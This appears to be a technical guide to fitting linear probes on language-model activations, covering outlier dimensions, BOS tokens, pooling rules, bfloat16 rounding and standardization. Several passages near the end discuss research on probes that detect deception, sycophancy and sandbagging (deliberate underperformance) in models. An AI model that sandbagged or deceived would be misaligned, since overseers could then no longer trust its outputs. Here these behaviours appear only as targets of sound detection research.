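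### Checking other layers and datasets

In BERT-type encoders, the same outlier dimensions tend to recur in every layer. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran 20,000 film-review sentences and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. Across all layers, dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.60% of BERT's vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 held the largest value in every vector, and dimension 77 held the smallest in 88.19%.

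Outlier dimensions vary more across layers in recent decoders. Macocco and colleagues found that most outlier dimensions in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list made at a middle layer will miss most of those in the last. Lists don't transfer between checkpoints either. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found outliers at different positions in the HuggingFace and Google versions of the same BERT-base configuration. They identified dimensions 308 and 381, while Luo and colleagues found 557, perhaps because the two groups used different checkpoints.

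A dimension that is large on only one dataset may reflect something particular to those texts, such as heavy punctuation, so it is worth repeating the ranking on a second dataset.

### What each definition counts

Most studies look for outlier dimensions in activations, but Kovaleva and colleagues searched the LayerNorm weights. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach, but counted a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it also harmed the model.

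| Study | Models | Rule | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT family | LayerNorm scale and shift both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half the layers | Dimensions with unusual weights, whatever their activations |
| Puccetti and colleagues | BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, a vision model | Unusual weights, and at least 5 times the usual damage when disabled | Only dimensions the model depends on |
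| Luo and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | Holds the largest or smallest value in most vectors | At most one high and one low dimension |
| Anthropic | Its own 200-million-parameter model | Absolute value above 6 at any token | Steady outliers and one-token spikes |
| Macocco and colleagues | Eight decoders, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Median among the most extreme 1% of the layer's values | Steady outliers, not rare spikes |

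These rules can give very different counts. Anthropic found 20 to 60 outliers among 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer, while the weight rule found two among BERT-base's 768. A fixed cutoff of 6 may also count more dimensions in late layers simply because the residual stream has grown. Kovaleva and colleagues had to adjust the weight rule too, relaxing the threshold to 2 standard deviations for RoBERTa and requiring a dimension to pass in only a third of the layers for BERT-large.

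### LayerNorm weights

In BERT, LayerNorm is the last step of each layer, so its learned scale and shift act directly on the activations. In layer 11 of BERT-base, dimension 381 has a scale of 0.185, against an average of 0.817, and a shift of 1.234, about 19 standard deviations from the average of −0.040. The output in this dimension is therefore close to constant unless the normalized input is extreme. Kovaleva and colleagues pretrained a smaller BERT and saw the unusual weights emerge after about 50,000 steps.

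These weights can't be the general cause, however. In most decoders, LayerNorm doesn't write into the residual stream. When Anthropic replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats every dimension alike, the activations were at least as heavy-tailed. He et al. removed the learned weights, and the resulting model had the highest K among the normalization variants they compared.

Normalization still plays a part. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without it, making other changes to keep training stable. K stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design, and the loss was similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that normalization has this effect because it lets a model shrink all the other dimensions by enlarging one. If that dimension makes up a share r of the vector's norm, the others are multiplied by √(1 − r²), which is 0.6 when r is 0.8.

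Qiu and colleagues' main evidence is that normalization then shrinks the large dimension to almost nothing. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, the learned scale for outlier dimension 304 was as low as 0.004, while most scales were near 1. When they gave a 2-billion-parameter model a gate that could do the rescaling directly, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. Why models need this rescaling is still an open question, as they acknowledge. For probing, the small scale matters more than the reason for it, because a probe on the raw residual stream receives dimension 304 at full size, while the model's next block may receive it 250 times smaller.

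### Position embeddings

BERT and RoBERTa add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Luo and colleagues found the outlier dimensions already extreme in some of these vectors. Dimension 588 was the largest entry in 99.8% of RoBERTa's vectors from the fourth position on. They also trained linear probes to predict a token's position and scored each dimension by the absolute value of weight times activation. The outlier dimensions scored highest in every layer, but this measure is biased towards large activations, which can score high even when they are nearly constant and don't help tell positions apart.

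Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position embeddings. The model with position embeddings had a dimension that held the largest value in 82.56% of vectors, and the model without them had no such outlier. But the second model's perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first, because it had no information about word order. It may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little.

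Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected entries of BERT's input embeddings, including the position vectors, and the distortion in later layers remained. Because they tested a trained model, they can't rule out that position embeddings cause outlier dimensions to form during training. Llama and Qwen models add no position vectors to their embeddings and still have outlier dimensions, so position embeddings are at most a cause in some older models.

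### Token frequency

A few tokens make up much of any text, and Puccetti and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions reflect this skew. In BERT-base, they found that the size of each outlier dimension correlated with how often the current token appears in data similar to the pretraining text, much more strongly than for random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked around layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in early layers, but disabling the dimension did the most damage in late ones.

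To test causation, they pretrained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights and changed the token frequencies. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Pretraining text | Full model | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
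| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the frequencies nearly removed the damage. But the swapped tokens also made the text noisier and the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues say may explain the result. The middle row counts against their further claim that the separator's high frequency contributes, because the worst outlier did more damage with roughly a tenth as many separators. They also found no outliers in models of proteins and audio, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. This fits the frequency account, though such models differ from language models in many other ways.

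Word frequency probably contributes to the outlier dimensions in BERT. It is also a practical concern for probes, because if the words in one class are more common than those in the other, a probe could separate the classes by frequency alone.

### The Adam optimizer

Adam adjusts the step size for every weight separately. Its update is

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the weight's gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, and ε a small constant. The division by √v depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. Most of a transformer's other operations do not, since rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave its output unchanged.

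Anthropic tested whether particular coordinates are special by computing kurtosis across the entries of each token's vector and averaging over tokens. If no coordinate is special, the entries should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has kurtosis 3. Kurtosis was far higher in the trained model, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. It performed as well as before, and its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. The researchers considered the Adam optimizer the most likely remaining cause, but did not think they had proven it.

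Later studies changed the optimizer. He and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, and the average K fell from 61.4 to 5.1 while perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. Keeping Adam but raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which makes the step sizes more alike, lowered K only to 43.6. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that rotating the gradients before Adam computes its running averages effectively eliminates outlier activations. *S2D* (2026) cites such findings to call the extreme magnitudes preventable artifacts of the optimizer.

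Adam is the best-supported explanation for why the extreme values sit in individual dimensions, but it isn't the only factor. Qiu et al. greatly reduced the outliers while still training with Adam, and He et al. attribute extreme cases to the combination of Adam and normalization.

Activations without outlier dimensions can still have a dominant direction that isn't aligned with any coordinate. A component of length 100 along a random direction in 1,280 dimensions changes a typical coordinate by only about 2.8. A ranking of dimensions could miss this component, although it would still dominate the mean vector or PC1. It is therefore worth also computing the norm of the mean vector and the share of variance along PC1, especially for models trained with a rotating optimizer.

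### Last-layer weights that favour frequent tokens

In recent decoders, last-layer outliers often have a more specific role. A decoder scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Macocco and colleagues fed eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and studied how the outliers affect these scores. They used only the last token's vector from each passage, so their sample excluded first tokens.

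In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", even when the model predicts "States". The other 5,084 dimensions have to outweigh this increase. With only its outlier dimensions kept, OLMo-2-13B still predicted 7.4% of the next tokens correctly, often by choosing "the". The extreme values in these dimensions seem to come from fixed weights. In Pythia-12B, 25 of the 43 unusually large entries in one leading direction of the last feed-forward block's output matrix fall on outlier dimensions, as do many large LayerNorm weights. In Llama-3-8B, only the feed-forward weights appear to be responsible.

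The account fits five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers contribute about zero to the scores of the tokens they favour, and in Stable LM 2 12B they don't clearly favour any token. Disabling the outliers makes most of the decoders predict common tokens less often, but Puccetti and colleagues found that it makes BERT predict them more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different architectures and definitions of outliers may explain this.

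### What happens when the model loses these dimensions

Disabling a few outlier dimensions can badly damage a model. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the LayerNorm scale and shift of two dimensions in every layer, 48 weights in all. The loss of BERT-base rose from 2.30 to 4.53 and that of RoBERTa from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 random LayerNorm weights had little effect. In a BERT-base model already fine-tuned for MNLI, accuracy fell by 27.9 points. Puccetti and colleagues repeated this over five fine-tuning runs, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Zeroing the outliers in the last layers of decoders lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 48.4% to 48.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

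These numbers don't measure what information a probe gets from the dimensions. Zeroing a dimension inside a running model changes the input to every later layer. If the zeroed dimension made up 80% of a vector's norm, normalization would make all the other entries about 1.67 times larger than before. Puccetti and colleagues also found that BERT's attention to separators and punctuation largely disappeared without the outliers. But a probe uses activations recorded from the intact model, and deleting one column of those activations leaves the others unchanged.

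Zero is also an unusual value for a dimension that is normally large. The model may need only a typical constant there, as Llama-3.2-3B does for its massive activations, and a constant gives a probe no information about the text.

Other dimensions may also contain the information that a task needs. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two dimensions before fine-tuning BERT, no task lost more than 2.9 points, compared with up to 44.1 points when they disabled them afterwards. Disabling them only in the last layer, which supplies the input to a classifier, had little effect on the language-modelling loss.

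A dimension can interfere with a probe even if removing it barely affects the model. Zeroing Gemma's six last-layer outliers lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, but their typical values were about 17 standard deviations above the layer's average absolute activation, so they could still dominate a penalized probe on raw activations.

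## Choosing which tokens enter the pooled vector

The simplest way to pool a text is to average its token vectors. The BOS vector holds no information about the text, but it can contribute more to that average than all the words together.

### What a BOS token does to an average

Take a text of T tokens that starts with BOS. Let b be the BOS vector, which is the same in every text, and m the mean of the other T − 1 vectors. The average over all tokens is

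average = b/T + m(T − 1)/T = m + (b − m)/T.

Suppose b has norm 3,600 and every other vector has norm 400, which is roughly the scale in GPT-2 Medium. The BOS term b/T then has norm 180 in a text of 20 tokens and 90 in a text of 40. The other vectors point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average has a norm below 400. If the 19 ordinary vectors in the shorter text were perpendicular to one another, their share of the pooled average would have norm 400 × √19 / 20, or about 87, which is about half the BOS term. Ordinary vectors in real models have a large component in common, so their share is larger, but that component carries little information about any particular text.

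The average also encodes text length. If the ordinary tokens have about the same component a along b in every text, the average's component along b is a + (‖b‖ − a)/T. This is linear in 1/T, so a probe that puts all its weight on that direction ranks the texts by length. The L2 penalty has little effect on this because a small weight is enough.

Centering doesn't remove the length signal. The mean of the pooled vectors contains b times the average of 1/T, so subtracting it leaves

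b × (1/T − average of 1/T),

which is zero for every text only if all texts have the same length. If half the texts have 20 tokens and half have 40, the BOS terms have norms 180 and 90 and their average has norm 135. After centering, the short texts sit 45 units on one side along b and the long texts 45 units on the other. The gap is 90 units, as it was before.

A label that correlates with length then inflates the probe's score. Suppose 80% of the positive texts have 20 tokens and the rest have 40, and the proportions are reversed for the negatives. A probe that uses only the BOS term gets an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80 without using any information about the words. Held-out examples from the same dataset won't reveal this, because they have the same imbalance. On texts of matched length, the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

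Such imbalances occur in real datasets. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that text length alone separated the classes with a score of 0.799 in a refusal dataset and 0.595 in a dataset on evaluation awareness (whether a model recognizes that it is being tested). A simple check is to fit a classifier on 1/T alone and report its score beside the probe's.

The derivation applies to any fixed opening, not only BOS. If every prompt starts with the same system message, its token vectors are also the same in every prompt, and their sum c adds c/T to the average. Twenty such vectors of norm 400 that point in similar directions have a sum of norm close to 8,000, more than twice the norm of the BOS vector.

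Delimiters cause a related problem in models such as Llama-2-7B, where the first period or newline has an extreme activation in nearly the same direction as BOS. A text with a period can have up to twice the extreme component of a text without one, so the average can encode punctuation as well as length.

### How exposed each pooling rule is

A probe on the last token's vector usually avoids BOS, and under causal attention that token can gather information from the whole text. In a single-sentence text, however, the last token may be the first period, which has extreme activations in Llama-2-7B. Texts that end in a period would then have huge values in a few dimensions, while texts that end in a word would not. A fixed closing phrase solves this by giving every text the same last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used this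 approach, ending most of the prompts around each sentence in words such as "Final answer:". The results then depend on the prompt. Over seven wordings, the accuracy of the paper's last-token probe varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points in three models, while that of a mean-pooled probe varied by 0.6 to 2.4.

**Mean of activations.** This rule has the full b/T term.

**Mean of scores.** For a given linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean vector, so b/T still contributes. But some researchers train the probe on single tokens, each labelled with the label of its text. The vector b then appears once per text, as a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other. If the two classes have equally many texts, the loss on these copies is lowest when b scores zero. Because b is so large, even a small weight along it would push the score far from zero, so training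 should keep that weight close to zero. Training on averaged vectors doesn't penalize the weight in this way, so the probe can use b/T. Converting each token's score to a probability before averaging also limits the effect of b, since no token can then shift the average by more than 1/T.

**Maximum of scores.** BOS has the same score in every text, and in each text it either sets the maximum or has no effect on it. Suppose BOS scores 12 and ordinary tokens score between −3 and 5. Every text then gets 12, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If BOS scores −12, it never affects the result. The maximum also has a length bias, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high score. Some researchers instead take the maximum of each dimension over the tokens before fitting the probe. BOS then sets the few dimensions where it has an extreme positive value to the same constant in every text, and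 the other dimensions are mostly unaffected.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists two compromises between the mean and the maximum. One averages the scores in a sliding window and takes the highest average. Only the first window contains BOS, but BOS makes up a tenth of a ten-token window however long the text is. The other weights tokens by a softmax over their scores, so a BOS token with a high score can get nearly all the weight.

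**Learned attention pooling.** An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It has a query vector q and a value vector v, and computes

weight of token i = exp(q·xᵢ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(q·xⱼ)

score = sum over i of (weight of token i) × (v·xᵢ).

The exponential makes this rule very sensitive to large vectors. Let q have norm 1 and a cosine of 0.01 with both b and an ordinary vector. The dot products are 36 and 4, so BOS gets e³², or about 8 × 10¹³, times the weight of the ordinary token, and the output is the same for every text. If the cosine with b is −0.01 instead, BOS gets essentially no weight. Training can find the useful sign, but the outcome depends on a tiny component of q. BOS may even help, since a probe can return a neutral score by putting its weight there when no other token is relevant, much as the model's own heads seem to use attention sinks.

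You exclude a token from an attention probe by setting its q·x to minus infinity before the softmax. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) does this for padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length. Zeroing the weight after the softmax works less well because the remaining weights no longer sum to one, and if BOS held nearly all the weight, they sum to almost zero.

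### Keeping extreme tokens out

**Dropping the first position** is the simplest remedy. It loses no text in a model with a BOS token. In a model without one, such as Qwen, it drops the first word, which is usually a small loss because later tokens can still attend to that word. This rule does not remove delimiters with extreme activations, document separators in the middle of a sequence, or sinks at other positions. It stops a single direction from dominating PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. The index needs care in left-padded batches, where position 0 of a shorter text holds padding and BOS comes later.

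**Masking by norm** drops every token whose norm exceeds a cutoff, say five times the median, at any position. When the cutoff is based on a published ratio, it matters whether that ratio compares single coordinates or whole vectors. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a robot-control model, the largest BOS coordinate was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median coordinate between layers 1 and 17. In a vector of 4,096 entries whose other entries all have size 1, a coordinate of 1,049 raises the norm only about 16-fold, from 64 to 1,051. A cutoff of a thousand times the median norm would not remove that token.

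Norm masking can also discard useful data, such as any information about the preceding words in the small coordinates of an extreme delimiter. The set of masked tokens changes from layer to layer as the extremes appear and disappear, so a layer-by-layer plot of probe accuracy would compare averages over different tokens. You can avoid this by building the mask from the layers where the extremes are largest and using it at every layer. If one class has more newlines than the other, the mask will remove more tokens from that class.

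**Delimiters and template tokens** can be identified from the text and masked without a threshold. The case for masking them is strongest in chat data, where every message has formatting tokens. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio found that such tokens made up 53% of a training example in one dataset, and masked them because they were diluting the signal. They also masked the system prompt in their deception data because it told the model to be honest or deceptive and so contained the label.

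Template tokens before a text are constant, but those after it can attend to the text and may summarize it, so masking all template tokens can discard some of the most useful vectors. A list of delimiters also depends on the tokenizer, which may merge a period and a newline into one token that the list doesn't contain. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* averages all tokens except BOS and whitespace-only tokens. It reports that Windows-style line endings, which remained in the data after a round trip through a CSV file, changed the tokenization and that this alone flipped the sign of a main result.

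**Normalizing each token before averaging** divides every vector by its norm, so BOS counts for no more than any other token. It keeps all the tokens, so it needs no list or threshold for excluding them. It discards the norms, which may hold information. It also reduces the pooled vector's dependence on sequence length but doesn't remove it, because the BOS term still has norm 1/T, which is 0.05 at 20 tokens and 0.025 at 40.

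The remaining length signal is concentrated in a few dimensions. In the earlier example of a vector with entries of 2,000 and 1,000, dividing by the norm turns the 2,000 into 0.894, which contributes 0.045 to the average at 20 tokens and 0.022 at 40. An ordinary normalized vector has entries of about 1/64, or 0.016, and averaging shrinks them further if their signs vary. The dimension with the largest entry therefore still mostly encodes length, and if you later divide each dimension by its standard deviation, it will count as much as any other.

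For most probing work, the best default is probably to drop BOS and any other fixed opening, then check the norms of the remaining tokens and mask any that are still extreme. Normalization is more useful in addition to masking than in place of it. No remedy completely removes the effect of text length on the pooled vector, because averaging over more tokens reduces noise and because vectors late in a text are computed from more context than early ones.

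### Adding up in low precision

Even with the right mask, rounding can make the sum inaccurate. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only seven bits after the leading 1, so it can represent just 128 values between one power of two and the next. Those values are 128 apart between 16,384 and 32,768, and 4,096 apart between 524,288 and 1,048,576, where the largest known massive activations fall.

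Suppose BOS has the value 20,000 in some dimension, which bfloat16 rounds to 19,968. If the next token's value is 50, the exact sum is 20,018, which rounds back to 19,968, so the token adds nothing. The same happens with every later value below 64. If 1,000 tokens of value 50 follow BOS, the true mean over all 1,001 tokens is 69.9, but the running sum stays at 19,968 and gives a mean of 19.9.

Even without BOS, the pooled vector can depend on sequence length because of rounding. If every token has the value 1, a running sum in bfloat16 stops at 256, because the next available value is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256. The mean of 1,000 tokens is then 0.256 instead of 1, while the mean of 200 tokens is correct.

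Converting the activations to float32 before adding them fixes the rounding problem, because neighbouring float32 values between 16,384 and 32,768 are only about 0.002 apart. Some library functions add in higher precision internally, but they may still round the result to the input format. Summing all the tokens and then subtracting the BOS vector does not help, because the rounding has already happened. Float16 has finer spacing than bfloat16, but extreme tokens can overflow it to infinity. Multiplying infinity by a mask value of 0 gives "not a number" (NaN), which makes the average NaN as well, so selecting the rows to keep is safer than multiplying the others by zero.

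### Pooling rules compared on real data

In October 2026, *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) still described systematic comparisons of pooling rules as sparse and domain-specific. The broadest so far, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, including academic tone and toxicity, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The best rule, a hierarchical form of window averaging, had an AUROC of 0.780 averaged over the concepts and models, compared with 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The first token scored 0.502, as expected if its vector is the same for every input. A separate rule named after BERT's CLS token scored 0.663. This score needs an explanation, because decoders have no CLS token, and if the rule used the BOS vector, it should also have scored about 0.5.

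The gap of 0.006 between the mean and the last token is smaller than the typical uncertainty Agarwal gives for an average over concepts (±0.0097). The last token scores higher than the mean in Llama (0.777 against 0.767) but lower in Mistral (0.751 against 0.768). On concepts of moderate difficulty, the best pooling rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The method Agarwal used to build the concept directions mattered more than the pooling rule, with a gap of 0.147 between the best and worst methods.

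The benchmark tests the b/T problem only weakly. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens, so with the norms above the BOS term would be 7 to 12, compared with 400 for an ordinary token. Where Agarwal built negatives by rewriting positives, the two texts could differ by at most 25 tokens, which further limits any length signal. For Llama she used layer 31 of 32, where the model may already have cancelled most of the extreme values.

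Five concepts, all built from rewritten pairs, scored at or below chance under every pooling rule. The causation concept averaged 0.389, too far below 0.5 to be noise. One possible cause is that cross-validation put the two members of a pair in different folds, so the probe learned a passage's wording with one label and was then tested on nearly the same wording with the other. If so, the scores for these concepts are not evidence about pooling.

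Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand compared three pooling rules on sentences from company reports: the maximum over tokens in each dimension, the mean, and the last token. They used 2,000 sentences for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance) and four models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. On the social topic, the maximum beat the last token in all four models. In Qwen-3-8B, the accuracies on that topic were 92.2% for the maximum, 91.1% for the mean and 90.3% for the last token. On the environmental topic, the same model got 95.0%, 94.2% and 95.1%, respectively. Each figure has an uncertainty of about one point, so many of the differences are within noise, although the social result is consistent across models. By contrast, the maximum lost to the last token in every case tested in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026).

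The best rule also depends on what the score is for. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and measured how well the probe's score followed that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean-pooled probe, and 0.61 to 0.89 for probes that used whichever rule had the best validation accuracy. An average reflects how much of a text is about a topic, while a maximum mainly reflects whether any of it is.

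Bajwa and Poesio tried each pooling rule with two ways of fitting the probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested probes for deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) on data unlike the training data.

| Probe and pooling | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
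| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The differences in AUROC are much larger than in PoolBench, and they match where the evidence lies in the text. The sycophantic and honest replies share most of their wording and differ in the last few tokens, so averaging dilutes the difference. In a high-stakes conversation any sentence may matter, so rules that use every token do better. Attention pooling is never first in the table, but it is close to the best on the last two behaviours. Agarwal, like Bajwa and Poesio, chose the layer with a mean-pooled probe, which may slightly favour the mean.

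Attention probes have a mixed record elsewhere. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them on activations from two small Gemma models, with a learned preference for early or late positions and, in some probes, several query vectors (heads). Eight-head probes mostly did better than mean pooling, while single-head probes gave mixed results. Mean pooling did better than last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and worse on another. On the second collection, eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token pooling. An attention probe can reproduce last-token pooling exactly by putting all its weight on the last token, but training is not guaranteed to find the best rule.

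A small 2026 experiment tested deception probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The experimenter trained the probes on 287 role-playing responses, some honest and some deceptive, and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, where the deceptive responses were cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and another averaged them over its last four tokens. The experimenter then replaced each test response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and scored the same probes again.

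| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit to the text raised the AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and still by 0.395 after the experimenter corrected an error in how the training responses were set up. The BOS token can't be the direct cause, because both averages excluded the prompt. The rules averaged different parts of the response, and the edit changed those parts differently.

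This result shows that a pooling rule can reverse a conclusion about formatting, but not how often that happens or which rule is better. The test used one model and one replacement sentence, which always put the answer near the end and removed the original reasoning. In early trials with Gemma-2-9B, the same edit barely changed the whole-response score, so the effect may be specific to Llama models. The interval covers only the choice of test examples, not variation from retraining the probes. A classifier given only the source dataset of each question reached 0.946, far better than any of the probes, so source differences may explain part of the scores. Three of the four AUROCs are also below 0.5, so those probes usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive, and an increase from 0.221 to 0.428 only brings the score closer to chance.

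## Centering and standardizing activations before fitting

After masking and pooling, the data form a table with one row per text (or per token) and one column per dimension. The columns can still differ in scale by a factor of a hundred or more. With μ as a column's mean and σ as its standard deviation, standardization replaces each value x by

z = (x − μ) / σ, computed separately for each dimension.

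Centering subtracts each column's mean, and standardizing also divides by the column's standard deviation. You can undo both steps exactly, so neither changes what a linear probe could in principle find. They still change many fitted probes, because most fitting methods favour columns with larger values.

### Which probes depend on scale

A logistic probe on raw activations has weights w and a constant b. A probe on the standardized activations with weight σw in each dimension and constant b + w·μ gives every example the same score. Every probe on one version of the data therefore has an equivalent on the other, so a fit that only minimizes the training loss ends with the same scores either way.

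That argument assumes the loss has a minimum. When a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, as it usually can with few texts, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The solver then stops without reaching a minimum, and the result depends on the scale of the activations. In practice, unpenalized logistic regression is invariant only when the examples far outnumber the dimensions.

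| Probe | Centering alone | Standardizing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty, at its minimum | No change | No change |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | No change if the constant is free | Changes |
| Difference of means | Adds a constant to every score | Changes |
| Nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance | No change | Changes |
| Nearest neighbour by cosine | Changes | Changes |
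| PC1 used as a probe | No change if the method centers anyway | Changes |
| Any probe stopped early | Can change | Changes |

Centering alone does little for penalized regression because the constant b absorbs the shift. It does change probes that have no constant or whose solver penalizes it, as scikit-learn's liblinear does.

Standardizing activations can greatly change the weights of a difference-of-means probe. If Δ is the difference between the class means in some dimension, the raw probe gives that dimension weight Δ. After standardization, its weight in raw units is Δ/σ², where σ is the dimension's standard deviation across both classes. Suppose one dimension has Δ = 2 and a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and another has Δ = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The raw probe gives the noisy dimension twice the weight of the clean one, while the standardized probe gives it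 about a fortieth of the clean one's weight. If the noise is normal and independent, the AUROC is about 0.57 for the raw probe and 0.76 for the standardized one.

### How a penalty treats small and large dimensions

Ridge regression, which predicts a number and uses the same L2 penalty, has an exact solution that shows the effect of scale. Take one centered feature x with standard deviation s and a target y. The probe minimizes

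average of (y − wx)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(s² + λ) = average of xy. Without the penalty, the weight would be the average of xy divided by s². The penalty therefore leaves the fraction

s² / (s² + λ)

of the original weight. With λ = 10, a feature of standard deviation 1 keeps 1/11, or 9%, and a feature of standard deviation 100 keeps 99.9%. After standardization both have a standard deviation of 1, and both keep 9%.

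Shrinkage affects AUROC only when it shrinks some weights by a larger factor than others. Suppose two features are equally informative, each with class means one within-class standard deviation apart and independent normal noise. Standardizing them and weighting them equally gives an AUROC of 0.84, while either one alone gives 0.76. A ridge probe with λ = 10 on raw features with standard deviations of 1 and 100 gets only about 0.78, because the smaller feature contributes little to its score.

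Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but when the scores are small, the fraction it keeps is about s²/(s² + 8λ), because the logistic loss curves less than the squared loss.

Only the ratio of s² to λ matters, so multiplying all the activations by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. If the spreads in GPT-J and Pythia are 4.8 to 20.1 times Llama's, as the norms are, the same λ on raw activations is effectively 23 to 404 times weaker for those models than for Llama.

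Changing the penalty can reorder a probe's weights while barely affecting its accuracy. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, fitted logistic probes for true and false statements to activations from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They expressed the weights using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every penalty. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 at C = 1, 18 at C = 0.1 and only 4 at C = 0.01 (a smaller C means a stronger penalty). They concluded that "the features the probe relies on" has no definite meaning for such a probe, and based their analysis on a direction with no penalty to tune. Rescaling the activations should have a similar effect, since it changes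 the effective strength of the penalty. However, training accuracy is a weak test, and held-out accuracy might have differed more between penalties.

### What a published λ means

The formulas above use the average loss over the examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also uses this form and tunes the penalty on a development set. Scikit-learn instead minimizes ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses. Dividing by C and by the number of examples n shows that this is equivalent to an averaged loss with

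λ = 1 / (2Cn).

Some researchers write 1/C as λ, so their "λ = 10" means C = 0.1. With 3,000 training examples, the averaged λ is 1/600, and a standardized feature keeps about 98.7% of its weight by the logistic formula, rather than 9%. The penalty also weakens as the training set grows, so studies that use the same C with different amounts of data have different penalties.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how much accuracy a probe can lose when regularization is too strong. Its probes classify standardized activations into 11 classes, with 64,000 training examples in the hardest case. Setting C = 1/n in scikit-learn, which is equivalent to λ = 0.5 with an averaged loss, lowered accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418. An averaged λ of 10 would be twenty times stronger, so the λ = 10 in deception studies most likely refers to a summed loss.

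### Probes stopped early

Stopping an optimizer early has much the same effect as a penalty. For the single feature above, each step of plain gradient descent with step size η and no penalty closes a fraction 2ηs² of the remaining gap to the best weight. The step size has to stay below 1/s² for the feature with the largest s, or that feature's weight diverges. If the largest s is 100, the limit is 0.0001, and at half that step size the feature reaches its best weight in one step. At the same step size, a feature with s = 1 closes only 0.01% of its gap per step. After 1,000 steps it has 9.5% of its best weight, close to the 9% it would have with a penalty of λ = 10.

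Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, which removes much of this imbalance but creates another. Every weight moves by roughly the same amount per step, so the score changes 100 times as much through the column with s = 100 as through one with s = 1. A step size that suits the small columns is then too large for the big ones and makes the score fluctuate from step to step.

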